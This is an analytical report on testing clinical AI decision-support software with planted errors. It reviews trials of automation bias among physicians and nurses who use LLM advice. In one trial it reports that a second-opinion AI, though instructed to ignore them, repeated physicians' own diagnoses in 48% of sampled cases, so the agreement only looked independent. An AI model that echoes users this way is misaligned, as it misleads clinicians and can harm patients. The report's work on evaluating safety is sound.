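Suppose the heparin software wrote this about the patient in the missing-warning scenario: "80 kg man on day 7 of heparin. At 18 units/kg/h his rate is 1,440 units/h. Platelets are stable, so continue." The weight, the day and the arithmetic are right, but the platelet count has fallen from 240 to 110. In the original scenario the software showed no warning, whereas here it gives the nurse a false reason to stop looking, alongside several true statements that she can quickly confirm.

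Language models make such errors without anyone planting them. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4 described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. One physician noticed the error and told the system, which agreed.

Catching a detail like this takes careful reading, and the advice can be long. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), radiologists received patients' scans with case descriptions that averaged 55 words. GPT-4's step-by-step explanations of the same cases averaged 189 words. Fluent prose may also make readers less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

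Readers can also accept one part of a text and reject another. Choudhury and colleagues cite earlier research in which intensive-care clinicians adopted some parts of an AI's treatment advice, rejected others or put off the decision. Testers should therefore track whether the planted detail stays in the text. A nurse who rewrites most of the heparin assessment but keeps "platelets are stable" has not corrected the error.

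### Trained physicians and flawed advice from ChatGPT

A trial in Pakistan comes close to scenario-based verification of written advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol. Physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

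All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the preprint that reports the results, gives these averages:

| | Error-free advice (22 physicians) | Errors in three of six cases (22 physicians) | Adjusted difference |
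|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points lower |
| Score for the most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points lower |

In the preprint, the 95% confidence interval for the 14-point difference was 8.3 to 19.7 points. With 44 participants, the size of the effect is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain it. A provider might train physicians about automation bias to meet the awareness goal in the EU AI Act, but such training evidently does not guarantee that they catch errors.

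The loss on the flawed cases was probably larger than 14 points, because the averages appear to cover all six cases, and three of those came with correct advice in both groups. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points across all six cases implies a gap of about 23 points on the flawed ones.

Some physicians also never saw the wrong advice. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. A physician who didn't open the recommendation avoided the error without detecting it, and might open the next one when busier. The test software should record whether each participant opened the advice, so that the analysis can separate participants who rejected an error from those who never saw it.

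The scores cannot be converted into an acceptance rate either. Physicians earned points for naming three plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against each, for the most likely diagnosis and for the next steps. The weights changed during planning. In an early registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the most accurate final diagnosis earned 2 points, roughly a tenth of the total. In the entry that MedPath reproduces, it earns 18 points, or 60% of the total if one supporting and one opposing finding count for each diagnosis. The heavier weight makes clinical sense because a wrong diagnosis does more harm than a missing piece of evidence, but it makes the size of the loss depend partly on how the points were weighted. The share of planted errors that reached the final diagnosis would be easier to interpret.

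The trial also had no control arm in the sense used here, because every physician could consult an AI. Its comparison group had good advice, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the absence of help from right advice. If the same physicians would have scored 76% without AI, most of the gap between 84.9% and 73.3% would be lost help, and the wrong advice would have left them only slightly worse off than working alone. If they would have scored 84% alone, nearly all of the gap would be harm. A third group without AI would show which is closer to the truth.

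### The same error from a colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) raised a different objection in a reply to the trial. They argued that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source, so a drop in scores after wrong advice does not isolate automation bias. A physician may also make a mistake after reading a referral letter that wrongly lists a patient as having no allergies, and nobody would call that automation bias.

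The objection is sound, because the trial varied whether the advice was right but not who gave it. The trial also scored physicians' answers without measuring whether they had checked the advice. A physician who compared ChatGPT's reasoning with every finding in the case and found it convincing would lose the same points as one who copied the diagnosis without checking it.

To separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of its supposed source, researchers could give physicians the same wrong advice under different names. One group would read that an AI wrote it, and another that an experienced colleague did. Two more groups would read the correct advice, one under each name. Researchers could then calculate how far wrong advice lowers scores under each name. Automation bias, in the sense of a particular tendency to follow machines, would be the difference between the two drops. If,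 hypothetically, wrong advice lowered scores by 14 points when attributed to an AI and by 10 when attributed to a colleague, 10 of the 14 points would come from misinformation in general and 4 from the source. The drop could also be larger with the colleague, if physicians are more suspicious of software than of each other.

Attributing the advice to a textbook gives a less exact comparison. A textbook doesn't discuss the individual patient, so the researchers would have to rewrite the advice as a general statement, changing the text as well as the source. If they attributed the advice to a colleague, they would be misleading some participants about who wrote it and would have to explain this afterwards.

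Such an experiment would need many more physicians. The first trial estimated one loss to within about 6 points. The difference between two such estimates, with 88 physicians in all, would be uncertain by about 8 points. Narrowing that to 4 points would take roughly 350 physicians, and even then a true difference of 4 points would be hard to distinguish from none.

This experiment is mostly unnecessary for someone who only needs to know whether errors get caught. The patient receives the wrong treatment whether the physician trusted the machine too much or would have believed the same advice from anyone. A test with planted errors and a control arm measures the danger in both cases.

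The manufacturer's best remedy depends on why physicians follow wrong advice. If they give software too much credit, displaying its error rate might help. If a plausible wrong statement misleads them whoever makes it, the better remedies are to keep wrong statements off the screen or to have physicians form their own view before seeing the advice. The reason also matters to a hospital that wants to replace a colleague's second opinion with an AI's, because it needs to know which source's errors its staff catch more often.

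### Testing a warning light

Scenarios can test a safeguard as well as a product. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Half saw only the recommendations, and the others also saw a nudge, a cue intended to influence behaviour without restricting choice.

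The nudge had two parts. One was a notice of how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical test sets. The other was a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, explains how the researchers planned to set the colour. Three language models from different companies each state their confidence in the recommendation, and the light depends on the average:

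- red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the test sets;
- orange if it is above that figure but below 100%;
- green only if it is 100%.

For example, if ChatGPT's accuracy on the test sets were 80%, ratings of 60%, 70% and 80% would produce a red light, and ratings of 85%, 90% and 95% would produce an orange one.

Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The nudge therefore probably helped, but the benefit could be very small. The light and the notice always appeared together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The gain is about half of the 14 points lost in the earlier trial, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the model and the physicians were different and nobody in the nudge trial worked with error-free advice throughout.

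The traffic light is itself an AI output, and planted errors may make it look more reliable than it is. The researchers wrote these errors into text that ChatGPT had produced, so ChatGPT and other models may easily recognise them as out of place. A mistake that a model makes unprompted may reflect a gap in training that other models share, and the three raters in the plan might then all rate it highly. One of them, GPT-5.1, was judging advice from its own model family. A fair test of the light needs some of the model's unprompted errors as well as planted ones.

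The experiment also needs cases in which the light is wrong. If heparin advice with a false platelet statement carried a green light, nurses might check it less carefully than they would with no light. If correct advice carried a red light, they might delay a treatment the patient needs. A higher average score could hide either problem, so the designers should report separate results for wrong advice and right advice, each with and without a warning.

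Ratings by several models are most useful for statements in prose. For a wrong number, such as a weight that contradicts the bed scale, a simple rule is more reliable.

### Bare diagnoses, lists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer and colleagues tested whether the form of the advice affects how well doctors use it. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a written description and scans. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output as a bare diagnosis, as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or as a chain-of-thought explanation, which sets out the reasoning step by step before reaching one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's own errors in the advice and added none.

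The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model. For the list, it counts only the top diagnosis. The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct.

| Format | Model right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Same diagnosis when the model was right | Same diagnosis when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 15 of 20 cases | 5.0 points higher (not significant) | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
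| List of five | 13 of 20 cases | 2.5 points higher (not significant) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Chain of thought | 16 of 20 cases | 12.2 points higher | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the model's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed far fewer wrong diagnoses than those who saw the list, but no fewer than those who saw only the diagnosis (about 30% versus about 28%). The extra accuracy came largely from cases in which the model was right, because the version with reasoning was right slightly more often and radiologists were more willing to follow it.

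A further analysis supports this reading. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, chain of thought had no significant advantage. They note that this excludes the cases where the format mattered most, and chain of thought still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for the AI's errors. The result is therefore good evidence that explanations can raise average accuracy, but not that they protect against errors. This fits with Jabbour and colleagues' finding that highlighted X-rays did little to offset a biased model.

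The result for lists of alternatives is more worrying. Radiologists who saw a list gave the model's wrong first choice in most cases, even though a list ought to remind doctors that the first answer may be wrong. In three of the seven cases where the first choice was wrong, the right diagnosis was further down the same list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five named options looks complete, so readers stop thinking of others. Offering several options may therefore not make errors easier to catch, which is relevant to FDA's rules for decision support software. Until 2026, those rules required software to offer more than one recommendation to qualify for an exemption.

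The percentages need some caution because GPT-4 got only four cases wrong in one format, five in another and seven in the list. Some of these cases may mislead radiologists too, so a radiologist who gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model may have reached it alone. The group without AI could show how often this happens if the researchers counted how many of its members gave each of the model's wrong answers.

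Because the study relied on natural errors, it also has no results for correct explanations paired with wrong diagnoses, a combination GPT-4 never produced with chain of thought. Designers can create this combination by planting errors. In the heparin test, the written advice might include correct reasoning that the platelet count has halved and that a physician should review the treatment, but end with "continue at 1,440 units/h". A nurse who reads the reasoning should object, but will continue the infusion if they read only the last line.

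### Stated trust and actual decisions

The vignette study by Choudhury and colleagues shows why users' answers about how much they trust bad advice would be weak evidence that they are suitably wary of it. A manufacturer might hope to rely on such questionnaires because they are cheaper than scenarios.

The researchers recruited 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians through a paid online panel. Each participant saw 21 short cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. In 11 of the cases, this advice was deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, then rated it from 1 to 7 for trust, transparency and how likely they were to act on it. The researchers averaged the three ratings into one trust score.

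After adjustment for other factors, participants scored wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than correct ones, so they had some sense of which advice was worse. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones.

Both results can be true if people accept any advice they trust enough. Suppose a nurse accepts every recommendation she rates 4 or higher. If she rates a typical correct one 5.5 and a typical wrong one 4.7, she has noticed a difference but will still accept both. Lower trust protects the patient only if it is low enough to make her stop and check. The study did not test whether individual participants behaved this way. Participants also rated each recommendation after deciding on it, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their decisions.

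Feedback did not obviously help participants catch the AI's errors. After every case, they learned whether the AI had been right, and they won or lost points for their decision. The AI was right in the first four cases and wrong in the fifth, where 28 of 68 participants (41%) accepted its error. They accepted the ten later errors 51% of the time. The later cases may have been harder, so this does not show that feedback made participants worse, but it also does not support the idea that nurses who have met one planted error will catch most of the rest.

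The 50% figure is weak evidence about nurses in general. The researchers could not verify the participants' credentials, and many of the cases would have required nurses to diagnose patients unaided, which the researchers did not mean to test. A physician had checked that each wrong recommendation was wrong, but a nurse might still have been unable to find the error from the description. Some participants may have accepted bad advice because they had no means of judging it. An untimed pilot would help to separate these participants from those who did not check.

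An exploratory analysis is consistent with this explanation. Participants' trust differed less between correct and wrong recommendations on cases they found difficult, and differed more among those with over ten years' experience. The researchers treat both results as hypotheses because the sample was small and they looked at many such combinations.

### Advice before or after the clinician's own judgement

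In the image experiments, experts who judged a case before seeing the AI's answer seemed harder to mislead, but no study had varied the order alone. Everett and colleagues randomised the order among seventy US physicians, who worked through up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other wrote down its own answers using conventional resources, then pasted them into the system and could revise them after reading the AI's opinion. The system also produced a summary of where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed.

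Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's output before answering and 82% when they saw it after writing a first answer, compared with 75% for those first answers. The overall difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which most affect a patient, the group that saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher.

This result may support showing advice first to improve average accuracy. But the study included no planted errors, and the AI alone scored about 87%, well above the physicians' unaided 75%. When advice is usually better than the reader's own answer, anything that makes readers follow it more will raise average accuracy.

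A made-up example shows how the same change can let more errors through. The physician and the AI would disagree in 100 cases, and the AI is right in 80 of them. If physicians who see the AI first follow it 90% of the time, they are right in 74 cases and accept 18 of its 20 errors. If physicians who see it second follow it 60% of the time, they are right in only 56 cases but accept only 12 errors. A hospital might reasonably prefer the first arrangement unless the six extra errors are the ones that kill patients. Everett and colleagues' averages cannot settle this, but repeating their trial with planted errors would.

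Asking for the physician's answer first also helps testers because it records what the physician would have done alone. The scores for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after physicians saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12. A safety reviewer would want to read those 12 cases, about 8% of the total. In the group that saw the AI's opinion first, the same harm could have gone undetected because there was no earlier answer for comparison.

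In the trial's second-opinion design, the AI also tended to repeat the diagnoses physicians pasted in, even though the researchers had instructed it to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it received them first, but in only 3% when it did not. A physician with a wrong diagnosis could therefore receive agreement that looks independent.

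Manufacturers can avoid this by having the model finish its analysis before it receives the clinician's answer. Testers can check for it by planting a different kind of error, one in the clinician's input. If a tester enters 3,168 units an hour for the 80 kg patient and asks for a second opinion, the software should flag the rate as wrong. If it approves the rate, it has failed, and testers can find this out before any nurse takes part.

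### Drafted messages and notes

Hospitals also use language models to draft text that a clinician then signs, such as replies to patients' messages and consultation notes. The clinician's job is to edit the draft, and a planted error matters only if it remains in the final text.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. In pilots with real messages, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always edited the ones they used. Researchers often measured the edits by counting the changes or by comparing the message's length before and after.

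The amount a doctor edits a draft reply is a poor measure of safety. Suppose a patient on a blood thinner asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The draft contains a warm greeting, advice to use rest and ice, and the sentence "Ibuprofen is fine with your medicines," although the combination can cause serious bleeding. A doctor could change half of the words by cutting the greeting and shortening the advice, yet still send the dangerous sentence. Changing only "fine" to "not safe" would remove the hazard.

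Reports from clinicians have a similar limitation, because they include only the errors that clinicians notice. A doctor may report few errors because the software makes few or because she barely reads her notes. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 UK general practitioners who used software that listens to consultations and writes the notes. In the survey, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, and about half considered the errors minor or insignificant. While 41% corrected nearly all of their notes, 16% corrected a tenth of them or fewer.

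A planted-error test can tell these two doctors apart. For messages, the researchers need a copy of the inbox that cannot reach a real patient, and *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* makes the case for an isolated platform of this kind. Each clinician might answer 20 messages, 4 of them with a harmful error in the draft. With 30 clinicians, that gives 120 chances to catch an error. The testers would sort the final messages like this:

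| What happened to the error | How to count it |
|---|---|
| The clinician corrected it | Caught |
| The clinician deleted it and the patient still gets the advice she needs | Safe, but possibly by chance |
| The clinician deleted it and left the patient's question unanswered | Unsafe, if the patient could come to harm |
| The clinician discarded the draft and wrote a correct reply | Safe, but possibly without reading the draft |
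| The error stayed in the message | Accepted |
| The clinician wrote a new message with the same error | Unsafe; compare with the control arm |

Some clinicians would recommend ibuprofen unprompted, so those in the control arm would answer the same messages without a draft. Clinicians in both arms would need the patient's medication list to recognise the danger.

Notes are harder to test because the source is a conversation. A doctor can recognise a false statement in a note only if she remembers what the patient said or can check a recording. Participants therefore have to conduct or watch the consultation before they review the note. The delay before the review also matters, because doctors who sign their notes at the end of a clinic have seen other patients in between. In the survey, 38% of the users said that consultations with several patients or carers in the room produced more errors,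 and 35% said the same of patients with complex histories, so these consultations may be good ones to test.

Omissions in notes need particular attention. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the software leaves it out, every sentence in the note can still be true. A doctor who reads the note carefully will not notice the omission unless they remember the allergy or the template has an empty field for it. Testers could compare templates with and without this field by counting how many final notes mention penicillin.

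## Simulated wards and simulated consultations

In a written case, the clinician receives a fixed set of facts and makes a decision. In a simulation, she has to gather the facts herself by examining a mannequin, reading a chart or questioning a patient, and she may miss one. She can also ask a colleague for help, or a colleague can persuade her to change her mind. Any of these can determine whether a wrong AI output reaches the patient.

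In a written version of the heparin weight scenario, the nurse has a photograph of the patient and a link to the bed-scale reading. On a simulated ward, she might ask the patient what he weighs, or never think about his weight. If she calls the pharmacist, someone has to answer, and that answer becomes part of the test.

Some experiments fall between simulated wards and simulated consultations. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants made urgent decisions about trauma patients while a voiceover described each case and a display showed further details. Three of the 12 recommendations they saw were deliberately wrong.

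Simulation before live use seems to be rare. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (2026) reviewed 20 studies and found only one that used a simulation before live deployment, which gave written cases to 14 physicians. *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm* (2026), which describes a simulation of AI leading the treatment of a diabetic emergency, urges regulators and health systems to consider requiring such tests before AI is used in high-stakes roles.

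### Unsafe doses at a simulated bedside

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors treat its effects on the circulation with fluids and with drugs such as noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure. Too much or too little of either can be fatal, but nobody has established the best dose for an individual patient. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 intensive-care doctors to choose doses for six simulated patients. The room contained a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart, and a researcher played the nurse, giving only standardised answers.

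The doctor followed the same steps for each patient:

1. She assessed the patient and chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour.
2. She rated her confidence and said whether she wanted support from a senior doctor, or a second opinion if she was senior herself.
3. A screen showed her the AI's recommended doses with four kinds of explanation.
4. She said how far she agreed, then gave her doses, her confidence and any request for help again.
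5. She said whether she would stop the AI's recommendation if a system were about to carry it out automatically.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real model. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, and the first was always safe. The unsafe ones were extreme underdoses or overdoses, such as a large increase in noradrenaline for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

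Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They could tell the two apart, but they would still have let about one in six unsafe recommendations go ahead.

The remaining 17% is not quite an acceptance rate for wrong outputs as defined for the heparin software. The question about stopping concerns a system that acts unless a doctor intervenes, whereas the heparin software waits for a nurse to set the pump. A doctor could also prescribe a different dose herself and still not consider the AI's dose dangerous enough to stop. The 29% is hard to interpret as under-reliance because doctors chose very different doses for the same patient before they saw any advice. Some who stopped a safe recommendation may have preferred another reasonable plan.

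Doctors who stopped the AI may still have been influenced by its advice. Doctors changed their noradrenaline doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. They changed fluid doses less after unsafe advice, by 40 ml an hour instead of 80. Their movement towards the advice, measured as a share of the distance between their first dose and the AI's, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice.

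Unsafe doses are further from what a doctor would normally give, so a doctor who moves only a small fraction of the way towards one can still change the dose a lot. For example, a doctor might plan to give 0.10, see a recommendation of 0.50, say she would stop it and then prescribe 0.18. Her answer would count as a success, although the wrong advice had nearly doubled her dose. Testers therefore need to record the final dose as well as the doctor's verdict on the AI.

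Several features of the study probably made errors easier to catch than they would be in practice. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses may have inflated the share of errors that doctors stopped. One in three recommendations was also unsafe, and doctors chose their own doses first, had no time limit and knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on new patients as they arrived.

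Other features of the study could have had the opposite effect. Each doctor made a single decision per patient and never saw what happened next. On a real ward, an overdose of noradrenaline would soon show on the monitor, and the doctor could lower the dose. The researchers also ran the study at a single simulation centre in London and recruited partly by convenience, so doctors at other hospitals might respond differently.

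### When asking for help counts as safe

The abstract of the same study reports that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe recommendations. That figure includes doctors who would not have stopped the recommendation but asked for a senior or second opinion. Doctors stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations and asked for help with about seven more.

The abstract compares this 92% with the 29% of safe recommendations that doctors stopped, but the 29% excludes requests for help. Doctors asked for help after 36% of safe recommendations, so including those requests would probably narrow the gap. Comparing 83% with 29% is fairer.

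Asking for help can be a safe response. A junior doctor who is unsure about a dose should call someone, and a test that marked this as a failure would encourage bad practice. In the study, junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%. Requests rose from 40% before any advice to 57% after unsafe advice, which suggests that the unsafe doses worried some doctors enough that they sought help.

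However, no senior doctor ever arrived in the simulation. Festor and colleagues assume that one would most likely have rejected the unsafe dose, but doctors with at least five years of intensive-care experience stopped only 83% of the unsafe doses themselves. Requesting a senior doctor also took just one word in the simulation. On a real night shift, it might mean waking someone, and the drug might already be running by the time they called back.

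*How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process* (Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated operating-room emergency with 14 teams, each with an anaesthetist and a nurse. The simulated patient developed malignant hyperthermia, a rare reaction to anaesthetic drugs that can become life-threatening within minutes. Half of the teams had Cassandra, a prototype display that lists possible diagnoses and the symptoms for each. A researcher in the control room updated it by hand to imitate automatic detection.

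Teams without the display often phoned a senior physician early. The researchers describe six teams that made this call. In five of them, the call did not influence the diagnosis, because the anaesthetist had already decided and used the call to justify the decision. Most teams with the display consulted it first and called the senior physician later, mainly to report their diagnosis and ask for more staff.

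Wolf and colleagues do not report planting any errors in the display, so the study cannot show whether the later calls would have let mistakes through. But it shows that software can change both when clinicians ask for help and what they ask for. A manufacturer that relies on senior doctors as a second check should therefore measure whether they are still consulted early enough to affect the decision.

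The heparin weight scenario has a similar weakness. It counts as safe any response in which the nurse holds the infusion and calls the pharmacist. Suppose the nurse says, "The patient is 176 kilos and the computer recommends 3,168 units an hour. Is that right?" The pharmacist multiplies 176 by 18 and confirms the rate. The call would catch the error only if one of them questioned the weight.

A simulation can test this by having a real pharmacist answer the phone without knowing about the planted error. The testers would then let the case continue until the pump starts and record these outcomes separately:

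| What the nurse does | What happens next | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the weight herself | Pump starts at 1,440 units/h | Caught by the nurse |
| Holds the infusion and calls | Pharmacist asks about the weight | Caught by the second check |
| Holds the infusion and calls | Pharmacist confirms 3,168 | Missed by both |
| Starts at 3,168, then calls | Pharmacist corrects the rate 20 minutes later | Unsafe, with a shorter exposure |
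| Starts at 3,168 without calling | Nothing interrupts the infusion | Missed by the nurse |

### Colleagues who support the software

Festor and colleagues also tested whether a nurse could persuade doctors to accept an unsafe AI recommendation. Each doctor had two unsafe cases. In one of them, after the doctor had said whether she would stop the AI, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change her mind. Two doctors, both junior, first stopped the recommendation and then allowed it. The doctor's decision did not change in 95% of cases.

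Two doctors are too few to estimate how common this is. In addition, a researcher played the nurse by reading from a script. A junior doctor might give far more weight to a nurse who has worked on the unit for 20 years, or to the consultant who will write the doctor's next reference.

In the anaesthesia simulation, the nurses were unscripted, and one used the software's output to influence the anaesthetist, who was hesitating between malignant hyperthermia and sepsis. The nurse pointed to the symptoms that Cassandra had marked in green, counted them aloud and compared the total with those for other diagnoses. The anaesthetist then committed to malignant hyperthermia.

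That diagnosis was correct. If the display had been wrong, though, the anaesthetist might have treated the nurse's argument as a second opinion when both opinions came from the same screen. A test of one clinician working alone would not reveal errors that spread this way.

The display also had effects that could help a team catch errors. Nurses who used it took a more active part in the diagnosis and reported a lower workload than nurses without it. Every team with the display ordered a blood gas test, which helps confirm the diagnosis, while some of the other teams did not. But teams with the display were slower to take precautions such as turning off the anaesthetic gas that triggers the reaction. Each group had only seven teams, so the study is more useful for identifying such effects than for measuring their size.

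For the heparin software, the designers could ask an actor to play the physician on the phone. The physician would say, "The software is usually right, just start it," in half of the sessions and, "Let me know what you decide," in the other half. Comparing the two groups would show how much more often participants accept the wrong rate after a casual endorsement. A third version, in which the physician sounds doubtful about a correct rate, would test whether colleagues can also cause under-reliance.

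### Using eye tracking to study checks

An eye tracker can show whether a clinician looked at the information that would have revealed an error. In the sepsis study, doctors wore glasses with one camera facing the room and two facing their eyes. Software counted fixations, which are moments when the eye rests on one point, and used printed codes around the room to identify what the doctor was looking at.

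*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reported that doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

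These results give little support to using explanations as a safeguard. They do not rule out a benefit, however, because Nagendran and colleagues calculated that they had too few participants to detect a difference reliably. Only 19 of the 38 doctors had usable eye-tracking data, and senior doctors were underrepresented in that group, making up 32% of it compared with 55% of all participants.

Doctors did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the patient after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues suggest that the doctors were not trying to find out why the advice was wrong. A simpler explanation is that they had finished assessing the patient a few minutes earlier and remembered the findings. A doctor who has just read a high blood pressure, for example, can tell that more noradrenaline is a bad idea without checking again.

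Doctors' ratings of each explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how much they looked at it. Like the trust ratings that Choudhury and colleagues collected, these ratings are weak evidence of what users do. Gaze has limits too, because a doctor can understand a good explanation at a glance or stare at a bad one without learning anything.

Eye tracking would be most useful for deciding how to fix the heparin software. If most of the nurses who start the pump at 3,168 units an hour never look at "Weight used: 176 kg", the designers could make the line larger or move it. If most of them do, larger type will probably not help, and the designers may need to block the infusion until someone confirms the weight.

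### Spoken consultations with virtual patients

In a consultation, the doctor's questions determine what information the AI gets about the patient. If she never asks about a recent long flight, both she and the software listening to the conversation may miss a blood clot in the lung. Researchers can study this with virtual patients, programs that play a patient and answer a clinician's questions.

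In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) recruited 13 family physicians from Madrid's public health service. Each held 20 spoken consultations from home, for a total of 260. The cases came from a set of 40 that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the patients, with instructions to answer only what the physician asked and not to reveal the diagnosis.

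The researchers randomly assigned each consultation to have visible AI support or not. The AI assistant transcribed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, reasons for them, and further questions or examinations to consider. It had no access to the written case. At the end, the physician submitted up to three diagnoses, which three other family physicians marked without knowing whether the AI had been visible.

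After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the correct diagnosis was among the three listed in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% of those without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was about 3 to 23 percentage points. The first diagnosis on the list was also correct more often with the AI (57% versus 48%), but that difference was not statistically significant. Consultations with the AI took about 11% longer.

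### Why the control arm needs a hidden suggestion

The AI assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. Physicians could see the wrong suggestion in 51 of those 98, and their first diagnosis matched it in 29 (57%). These matches alone do not show that the physicians followed the AI.

But as with the radiologists who gave the same wrong diagnoses as GPT-4, some of these physicians may have made the mistake on their own. In a consultation, the physician may also have failed to ask the question that would have pointed to the right answer, so neither she nor the AI had that information.

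To estimate how often physicians make the same error as the assistant without seeing its output, Cusacovich and colleagues ran it in the background of the unassisted consultations. The assistant was wrong in 47 of them, and physicians' first diagnosis matched its error in 19 (40%). After adjustment, physicians matched an incorrect suggestion 55.8% of the time when they could see it and 38.8% when they could not. Over-reliance could therefore account for about 17 of the 56 percentage points.

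The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 3 points lower to 37 points higher (P=.09), so the true effect could be large or zero. The result supports running a larger study, but it does not establish over-reliance or show that the assistant is safe.

The published totals can also be used to roughly compare how physicians did when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The counts below are unadjusted. The counts in the last two rows come from subtraction, assuming the AI was right in every consultation where the researchers did not class it as wrong.

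| Physician's first diagnosis | AI suggestion visible | AI suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, physician made the same error | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| AI wrong, physician was correct | 6 of 51 (12%) | 14 of 47 (30%) |
| AI right, physician was correct | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

Seeing the AI's suggestion increased physicians' agreement with it by about 18 percentage points when it was right and 16 when it was wrong. If these counts are representative, the physicians became more willing to agree with the AI without becoming much better at judging when to agree. When the AI was wrong, they reached the correct diagnosis less than half as often as they did unaided. The numbers are small and the same 13 physicians appear throughout, so the pattern is only suggestive.

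Hiding the assistant's suggestions in the unassisted consultations still leaves the comparison imperfect. The visible assistant also proposed questions, and physicians who asked them changed the conversation on which its suggestions were based. The errors that remained in the assisted consultations could therefore differ from those in the unassisted ones. The assistant's error rates were similar in the two groups (36% and 39%), which is reassuring but does not rule out such a difference.

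Planted errors make the control arm simpler. The heparin software always recommends 3,168 units an hour in the weight scenario, so the testers do not need to run it in the background. They can give the case to nurses without the software and count how many set the pump to 3,168. If 5% do so unaided and 35% after seeing the recommendation, the software raised the error rate by about 30 percentage points.

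### Reasons for caution about the consultation study

Medsys AI makes the assistant, provided it for the study under a licence, and is listed among the authors' affiliations. The researchers reduced the room for bias by using independent markers and publishing the data and analysis code, but some design choices favoured the product. Physicians without the assistant could not search the internet, consult guidelines or call a colleague, all of which they could do in an ordinary clinic. The 12-point gain in accuracy is therefore relative to physicians working without help, and an ordinary reference source might have provided part of it.

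The assistant used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and a smaller version of the same model. The physicians took part in April and May 2025. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes on these cases, so we can infer little about current products from the 98 wrong suggestions. Physicians may still respond to wrong suggestions in the same way, though they might check a better model less often.

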